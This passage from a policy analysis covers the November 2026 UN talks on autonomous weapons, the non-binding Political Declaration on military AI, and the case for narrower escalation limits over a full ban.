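The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026), the UN secretary-general asked delegates to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

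The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The final document instead directs a group of government experts to draw up an instrument by consensus, but leaves open what kind it will be. A Japanese news report based on the document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), says the group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. The group's report will recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This is some progress, because the group's previous task was only to list possible elements of such a text.

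| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

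The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting to ratify it, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Jurist reports that Russia argued existing law already governs these weapons, and that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, delegates at about two in the morning were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text was weaker, with "negotiate" changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions removed. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, says that Russia or the United States can now veto any later move to binding rules. Every other member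 can too, because the convention works by consensus.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority. On 29 October, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and several of those most likely to fight at machine speed would probably stay out.

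In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States described the expert group as focused on international humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war. Escalation is not the main subject of the talks, but some of the elements that the conference endorsed would help keep it under human control. According to the list in 日本時事新聞, states should limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of operation, and be able to deactivate it where feasible. Those limits also reduce the number of attacks a commander didn't foresee. None of the listed elements deals with automatic counter-attack or keeping rival forces apart.

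The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Banning unpredictable weapons would remove one cause of accidental escalation, but it would not prevent two predictable weapons from triggering each other, as the Amazon sellers' two simple pricing rules did.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. The endorsing countries say that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, that systems should be rigorously tested, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The ability to switch off a system is the most directly relevant to escalation, but it helps only if someone notices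 the behaviour in time.

The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, so it does nothing to reassure the United States about its main rivals. It is more likely to be useful among allies, because their weapons would operate side by side in a war, and one country's weapons could draw the others into a fight.

### A ban or narrower limits?

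Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons. They consider a moratorium too easy to break, and think a code of conduct based on existing law would not improve stability. They also discuss an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or prevent encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They expect states to refuse because complying would mean giving up too much military capability.

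That objection applies even more strongly to their own proposal, since a full ban would take away more capability than a limit on encounters. They reply that a ban might offer states enough benefits to make a serious effort to verify it. A ban would also address the killing of people by machines, which the narrower limits do not.

A ban on autonomous weapons would prevent a flash war between drone swarms if every state obeyed it, but people could still lose control of escalation in other ways. Officers would still approve lists of targets that software had ranked, and leaders would still have little warning of a nuclear attack. Most versions of a ban would probably also have to exempt ships' defensive guns, which can set each other off at close range.

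A ban is also weakest once a war begins, which is when it matters most, because a state could then switch thousands of remotely controlled drones to autonomous attack. A rival that expected this would have reason to prepare to do the same.

Separation and a defence-only rule are less vulnerable to cheating. A rival can see a fleet's position, and a state that follows both rules still decides for itself whether to retaliate, whatever the other side does. A state can also forbid its drones to attack missile-warning radars without a leader's approval, because it has its own reasons to avoid nuclear war. These limits are a disadvantage in battle, and governments would loosen many of them once a large war was under way. But they would apply during the crisis before it, when leaders can still choose not to fight.

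Narrower limits therefore look like the better first step for keeping people in control of escalation, and they would not prevent a later ban. Rivals could begin by promising not to counter-attack each other's territory automatically. They would give up very little, since they usually have hours to decide on retaliation.
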